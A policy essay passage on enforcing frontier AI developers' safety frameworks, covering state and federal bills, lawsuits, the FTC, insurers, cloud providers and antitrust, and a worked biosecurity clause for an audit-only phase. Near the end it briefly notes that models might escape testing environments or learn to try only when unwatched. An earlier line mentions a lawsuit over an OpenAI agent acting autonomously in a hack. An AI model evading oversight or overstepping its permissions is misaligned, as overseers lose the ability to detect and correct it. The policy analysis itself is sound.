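Early in December 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and state Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to impose what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls "speed limits". The bill would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers may use for AI that improves itself, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter, and independent checkers would verify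 the developers' monthly safety reports.

Unlike SB 53, this bill would impose a limit that developers don't set themselves. Computing power is also easier to measure than the pace of research, though sorting it into categories would be harder than measuring the total. For example, if a model rewrites software that both serves customers and trains its successor, the developer has an obvious reason to record the computing time as customer service.

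### Lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

Private plaintiffs can sue under existing laws. After the Hugging Face hack, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco. Duball reports that the suit accuses the company of violating California's computer-fraud law. The plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't use its agent's autonomy as a defense.

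On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws on unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The groups cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

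Courts can get more information than most regulators, because a judge can order a company to hand over its internal emails. They can also award damages or forbid an activity. But they usually act after somebody has been harmed, and a developer may release several generations of models in the years a case can take. A judge may also be reluctant to halt an industry under a general law about business practices.

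Lawsuits can still affect a developer before any verdict. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Like the furniture maker, an AI developer can't yet estimate its liability, but it could lose far more, and that may be reason enough to be careful.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, may also be able to enforce voluntary promises. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and it reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

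The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. A company that advertises a safety policy and secretly ignores it may be deceiving its customers, whichever document contains the promise, so the FTC could enforce commitments that a developer had left out of its California compliance framework. It would have a weaker case against a company that changed its policy openly, as Anthropic did with the pause. If the FTC punished broken promises without requiring developers to make any, it would give them another reason to promise less.

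### Insurers, customers and cloud providers

Insurers could encourage developers to follow their own frameworks by charging lower premiums to those that do. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies.

When an insurer excludes a loss from coverage, the AI company has to pay for it, which gives the company a general reason to be careful. But the exclusion doesn't specify which safeguards to install, and the insurer has no reason to check them. A policy priced on the results of an outside audit would show the company which safeguards it needs and give the insurer a reason to check them. To set that price, an insurer would need a history of claims, and none exists for the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

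Large customers can ask for audit reports before they sign a contract, or reserve the right to leave if a developer breaks its framework. But few can do much alone. Bulk senders can't avoid Gmail, whereas a developer that loses one bank as a customer can usually sell to another. A customer that leaves also has to rebuild its software around a different model, which may be worse.

Cloud providers have more leverage over AI developers than any customer does. A frontier developer can't train a model without enormous amounts of computing power, and only a few companies can supply it. Those companies could require an outside audit as a condition of supply, much as Mastercard holds banks responsible for their merchants.

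Cloud providers have little incentive to enforce AI developers' thresholds. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so each would lose revenue and hurt its own investment by cutting that developer off. Google also competes with the developers it would be judging. Providers can see how much computing power a customer uses, but they don't normally see the results of its safety tests. A law will probably have to require providers to enforce the thresholds and give them access to those results.

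### When developers act together

If no outsider is willing to act, developers could agree among themselves to respect their thresholds, so that each could delay a model without falling behind the others. But competition regulators are suspicious of agreements between rivals to hold back products, because these usually leave consumers with less choice and higher prices.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported it. On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the public statements amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors.

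The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, not just that several executives held the same opinion. Companies can reach the same conclusion independently, and executives are free to ask the government for regulation. Still, the case is a warning to anyone considering a written agreement to delay. After the White House meeting, Jensen Huang of Nvidia praised the developers for "moving together as one", wording a competition lawyer would have avoided because it suggests coordination.

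Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Whether developers need antitrust guidance or something stronger may depend on what they want to agree on. Sharing a method for testing biological risks doesn't restrict what anyone can buy, so guidance may be enough to reassure them. An agreement not to release a model until all of them have stronger safeguards directly limits supply, so a company's lawyers would probably want an exemption or a government order first. Google and Yahoo announced matching email rules on the same day, but those rules covered what each would accept on its own servers and didn't keep either company's product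 from its customers.

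## What carries over to AI frameworks, and how to write an audit-only phase that ends

A furniture maker deciding whether to set p=reject and a frontier developer deciding whether to hold back a model face some of the same problems. The developer also faces problems that exist only in AI, so a method that worked for email could fail for AI.

### What the two have in common

Voluntary enforcement is harder because whoever enforces a standard gets only part of the benefit. The furniture maker bore a quarter of the fraud that p=reject would have prevented. A developer that delays a model loses sales and falls behind its rivals, while nearly everyone it protects is outside the company. Holden Karnofsky led the work on the version of Anthropic's policy that dropped the pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one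 of the higher thresholds "could be extremely damaging to the company", with little visible benefit to the public.

Disclosure can also replace action, which makes enforcement harder. A domain owner can satisfy Gmail with a DMARC record that requests no action. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish risk reports and a roadmap but "doesn't force us to make either one good". He expects outsiders to compare companies' reports and pressure the companies whose reports are weak. That may work for a few closely watched companies, but DMARC records are public too, and half a million domains are still at p=none.

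In AI, as in email, an outsider can make enforcement easier by changing an organisation's incentives. A public goal can also help, up to a point. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak if the old policy hadn't made resistance to jailbreaks a company goal. The filters that block jailbreaks needed work from many teams that had other priorities. Somebody had to build them into the production systems, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and decide who could have an exemption. DMARC stalls in many organisations because nobody can make the marketing department cooperate. At Anthropic, a written goal and an officer who followed it up apparently solved a similar problem. But the goals for the next safety level produced no such urgency, because nobody saw a realistic way to reach them.

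### Where AI is different

A mail server gets its DMARC verdict almost instantly because it only has to check whether the domains match. Herr and Levine note that a pass doesn't make a message safe. AI safety standards are much harder to enforce because a developer has to judge safety directly, by asking whether a model would help someone do serious harm, and the answer can take months. Anthropic spent more than nine months in what Karnofsky calls the "grey zone", when its biology tests couldn't show that the risk was either low or high.

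Developers could avoid some of the uncertainty. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises frameworks that compare a new model with existing AI instead of with what people can do without AI. If every model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a developer can accept each increase and end up with a risk it would have refused at the start. Many frameworks also don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, so two honest evaluators could reach opposite verdicts from the same data.

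Mistakes are harder to reverse in AI, which makes enforcement more urgent. A company that regrets setting its DMARC policy to p=reject can edit one line in its DNS records. An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recover stolen model weights or undo an attack that the model helped with.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a six-week delay costs a developer $11.5 million. The delay lets it add a safeguard that would prevent a $1 billion disaster, and *q* is the chance of that disaster without the safeguard. Society gains from the delay if *q* is above 1.15 per cent, because *q* × $1 billion is then more than $11.5 million. If the developer would bear only 5 per cent of the damage, the developer gains only if *q* is above 23 per cent. (These figures are invented.) Between those two values, the delay is in society's interest but not the developer's.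 A test that leaves experts divided is unlikely to distinguish a 3 per cent chance from a 20 per cent one, so an unclear result is most likely to do damage where the two interests conflict.

A few frontier developers are easier to supervise than millions of domain owners. But they compete on speed, and enforcement would slow them down. Each carrier that filtered bad routes made filtering less disruptive for the next, whereas a developer that pauses gives its rivals time to catch up. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity.

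Amodei says competition for staff can also spread safety practices. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This could spread practices that demand little of a company, such as publishing risk reports, but it's hard to see it spreading a long pause. The race therefore makes voluntary enforcement harder and outside enforcement more urgent.

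Finally, an AI developer often grades "its own homework", as GovAI puts it, whereas somebody else's server checks a domain owner's mail. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. Self-grading makes enforcement harder and gives outsiders a reason to doubt even an honest result.

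### The parts of an audit-only phase

An audit-only phase lets developers and regulators find out what a test measures before anything depends on it. Experience with internet protocols provides stronger evidence for some ways of ending the phase than for others.

| Part | Closest evidence from protocols | Support for using it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| An end date | Federal agencies and certificate authorities acted as deadlines approached | Good |
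| An exit test fixed in advance | Chrome published its rules for receipts before enforcing them | Fair, because AI tests are far less exact |
| A default if the test is inconclusive | Chrome rejects certificates whose receipts it can't verify | Only plausible |
| An outsider who decides | Google and Homeland Security set the dates and checked compliance | Good |
| Consequences that rise in steps | Gmail delayed some failing mail before it began refusing it | Fair, though nobody tested a rollout without steps |
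| New models first | Chrome's logging rule left existing certificates alone | Only plausible, because models don't expire |
| Public reasons for any delay | Google explained why it postponed the logging deadline | Only plausible |

An audit-only phase needs an end date that triggers enforcement. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would fine developers at least $1 million a day if they released an advanced model without taking part in a government testing programme. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, but the bill doesn't put that recommendation into force. The programme would close after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so if Congress did nothing, monitoring would end without enforcement to replace it.

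Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, suggests that they could begin with a lighter system and revisit it as models advance and outside evaluation matures. It gives no date for that review, so the lighter system could last indefinitely, as a DMARC policy of p=none can.

Dates that companies set for themselves may slip. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compared the notice AI companies promised before retiring a model with the notice they gave. The comparison was possible for only two models, one from Mistral and one from OpenAI, and both got three months' notice instead of the promised six. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are a reason to put the end date of an audit-only phase in a law or contract.

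A fixed end date may also come too late, because AI moves quickly. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) borrows an approach from aviation certification. A governance document would list the events that end its validity, set an interval after which somebody must recheck it even if none of those events has occurred, and name the person responsible. An audit-only phase could likewise end on a set date or when a model reaches a stated level of ability, whichever comes first.

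People disagree about how much of the exit test to fix in advance. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that very detailed rules can't anticipate every contingency, and prefers broad standards that let regulators decide what evidence calls for action. That flexibility works well for individual test questions, which go out of date, but it's riskier for the pass mark, because a developer that has seen its result will favor a mark that suits it. A sensible compromise would be to fix the comparison group and the pass mark in advance and let the evaluator choose the tasks.

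A simpler trigger, such as the computing power used in training, is easier to check but needs regular updating. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes two ways to update it. A regulator can revise the threshold, or the threshold can adjust automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the computing power used to train the largest model. Automatic adjustment avoids arguments over each revision, but as the largest models grow, it would exempt older models that are as dangerous as before.

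Under DMARC, an owner who never decides stays at p=none. By the calculation above, an unclear result in AI should lead to more caution. But a rule that halted a model until somebody proved it safe could keep it halted for years, and the developer would probably fight or abandon the rule. Extra safeguards are a more realistic default. Anthropic effectively chose that default in May 2025, but that is only one case, and the safeguards were affordable.

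The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, takes the opposite approach to emergencies. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for 45 days or, after a written finding, for 90 days. The order would then expire unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the government would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Automatic expiry is a reasonable protection against officials who might keep an order in place indefinitely, but as a general rule for tests, it would return every unclear case to the market.

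Many of the outsiders who would decide don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says of OpenAI's regulatory proposal that policymakers would have to build much of what the system needs to work. It adds that the evaluator in that proposal could not block a release, whereas Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse one.

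Anthropic proposes requiring developers to hire an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. To stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, it suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. Random assignment would make AI testing more like email, where the sender can't choose which server checks its message.

Penalties that rise in steps give a developer a chance to correct a mistake before they become severe. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that broke its own framework could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. For the hypothetical six-week delay, that is up to $42 million, so obeying would be cheaper if the chance of paying the full penalty were above about 27 per cent. Defying an emergency order could cost ten times as much, which lowers that threshold to just under 3 per cent.

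Some steps don't involve money. The measures in the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) include moving an operation that depends on an AI system to a backup or an earlier version, so a bank could keep working while the regulator examined the new model. Regulators also need to be able to skip steps, because a gradual response would be too slow for a model that is already helping somebody build a weapon.

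Enforcing a standard on new models first spares customers who have built products on old ones. Chrome could exempt old certificates because they all expired eventually, but a developer can keep selling an old model indefinitely, so the exemption needs an end date. A developer might also present a new model as an update. The FRONTIER Act would count substantial modifications as new models and give the Commerce Department 180 days to define them.

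The case for making developers publish their reasons comes mainly from inside Anthropic. Karnofsky reports that when colleagues considered changing the company's filters, they often mentioned having to explain the change in the next public report. He thinks this discouraged changes that would increase risk, though it didn't rule any out. The effect would presumably be stronger if the developer also needed an outsider's permission.

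### One clause, written twice

Suppose a developer's framework contains this pledge:

> If testing indicates that a model could give substantial help to people trying to make a biological weapon, we will take appropriate action, which may include delaying its release.

A version with all the parts would be longer:

> 1. Until 30 June 2027, an outside evaluator will test our new models and publish the results, but only a failed test will delay a release. A failed test ends this audit-only phase at once.
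> 2. The evaluator will give harmless laboratory tasks to volunteers with basic biology training. Half will use the model and half will use no AI. The model passes if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase in success rate with the model is below 10 percentage points, and fails if the whole interval is above 10 points. Any other result is inconclusive.
> 3. After the audit-only phase, we will offer a model with an inconclusive result only to vetted customers, with filters on biology requests. These limits apply until the model passes or the evaluator confirms that the filters meet a published standard.
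> 4. A public agency will assign the evaluator at random from its approved list.
> 5. We will not release a model that fails until the evaluator has confirmed its filters and the security of its weights. If we break this rule, we will pay $1 million a day, and the agency may order us to move customers to an earlier model.
> 6. These rules cover new models first, and all our models one year after the audit-only phase ends.
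> 7. The agency may postpone a date once, by up to 60 days, if it publishes its reasons the same day. If we weaken this clause, the change will cover only models whose training starts at least six months later.

In August 2027, the evaluator tests a new model on 200 volunteers. Of the 100 who use it, 30 complete the tasks, compared with 22 of the 100 who don't. The increase is 8 percentage points, and its confidence interval is

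8 ± 1.96 × √(30 × 70/100 + 22 × 78/100) ≈ 8 ± 12,

or from about −4 to 20 points. The model may give no help at all, or it may nearly double the success rate.

Under the short pledge, the company's executives could release the model on the grounds that the interval includes zero, so testing did not "indicate" substantial help. More cautious executives could equally delay the release because the interval reaches 20.

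Under the long version, the result is inconclusive, so the company releases the model only to vetted customers, with filters. A larger test probably won't settle this, because if the true increase is 8 points, the evaluator would need about 3,700 volunteers in each group to bring the top of the interval below 10. The company's practical option is to build filters that meet the standard, and it can start immediately.

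In September, a competitor releases a similar model to everybody, without filters. The company with the short pledge can now argue that attackers will use the competitor's model, so restricting its own would achieve nothing and the "appropriate action" is to do nothing. If the company had released first, the competitor could have made the same argument.

The long version gives the same result as before, because the volunteers in the comparison group don't use any AI. The company keeps its restrictions and probably loses customers. But the clause doesn't bind the competitor, and if attackers can easily use the competitor's model, the restrictions prevent little harm.

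Karnofsky (2024), in a proposal for if-then commitments, suggested an escape clause that would let a developer stop following its commitments if another developer that didn't follow them was close to building more capable models. According to GovAI, Anthropic's old policy had such a clause in a footnote, which made its pledge to pause less absolute than it looked. GovAI also warns that using the clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its own model added little risk, even if it added a lot.

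A safer escape clause would let the agency decide, after testing the competitor's model, whether to lift the restrictions. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that it wanted to proceed with a model that hadn't passed. METR suggested similar openness when it first promoted these policies. A law covering both companies would be better, but it might not cover foreign developers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a five-year international cap on computing power, but even it includes a right to withdraw, because a country that hasn't signed might develop frontier AI.

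The long version also depends on someone outside the company. A developer can't require an agency to assign evaluators, and the developer could delete paragraph 7 along with the rest. One critic in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. A law or contract would have to stop the developer from removing the clause.

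### The case against enforcing early

Ziosi and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which acting too soon can entrench ineffective policies but waiting can leave society exposed. Karnofsky gives a possible example from Anthropic. Its old policy directed a lot of effort toward protecting model weights, including limits on how much data could leave the company's network. He worries that this took attention from less glamorous security work that would have guarded against more kinds of attack. If a law had required the same measures, Anthropic would have found it much harder to change course.

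The remedy is to let the test expire while the duty continues. In the worked clause, the laboratory tasks and the pass mark could lapse after a year, and every model would then count as inconclusive until the agency approved replacements. That would give developers a reason to help improve the test. Expiry wouldn't help if the whole approach were wrong, as it was with key pinning, so the law should also let the agency suspend the clause and explain why.

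Enforcement may also penalise developers for reporting bad results honestly, which is partly why Karnofsky wanted the pause removed. A less drastic option is to respond to bad results with measures developers can tolerate, such as filters and limited access, and to have an outsider run the test.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, recommends aviation's approach to incident reporting. People in aviation who promptly and voluntarily report a near miss almost always escape discipline, and commercial aviation has about one fatal accident per 100 million flights. An AI law could similarly waive fines for incidents that a developer reports within three days and increase them for incidents it hides, without taking away victims' right to sue. It should be careful about waiving anything else. LawAI, a legal research group, warns that protecting developers from lawsuits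 is a gamble while nobody knows how large the risks are.

The same commentary raises a problem that email doesn't have. If developers must report every model that escapes its testing environment, they may train models not to try, or accidentally train them to try only when nobody is watching. Reports would fall in both cases, so the evaluator needs access to the model itself and shouldn't treat a drop in incidents as proof of safety.

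Another objection is that strict rules favour established companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. To address this objection, most proposals exempt smaller companies. Anthropic's proposal would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train their models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

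The FRONTIER Act would have three tiers. Everyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish safety information and report incidents. Larger developers would also need a framework and an annual audit, and the largest would need a licensed verifier to assess them continuously. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, argues that this spares start-ups "unnecessary federal red tape" (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

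But a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. Only the largest developers' verifiers would have to alert the Commerce Secretary to an imminent catastrophe, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates there are about five such developers. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on a model's abilities may eventually make more sense.

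Legislators could base the number of reports a developer must write on its size, and base whether it can sell a model without safeguards on the model's test results. A start-up with a dangerous model would then need the same filters as Anthropic. Anthropic suggests a common industry fund to keep evaluators independent. That fund could also pay for the start-up's test, much as free certificates let small websites meet Google's demands for HTTPS.
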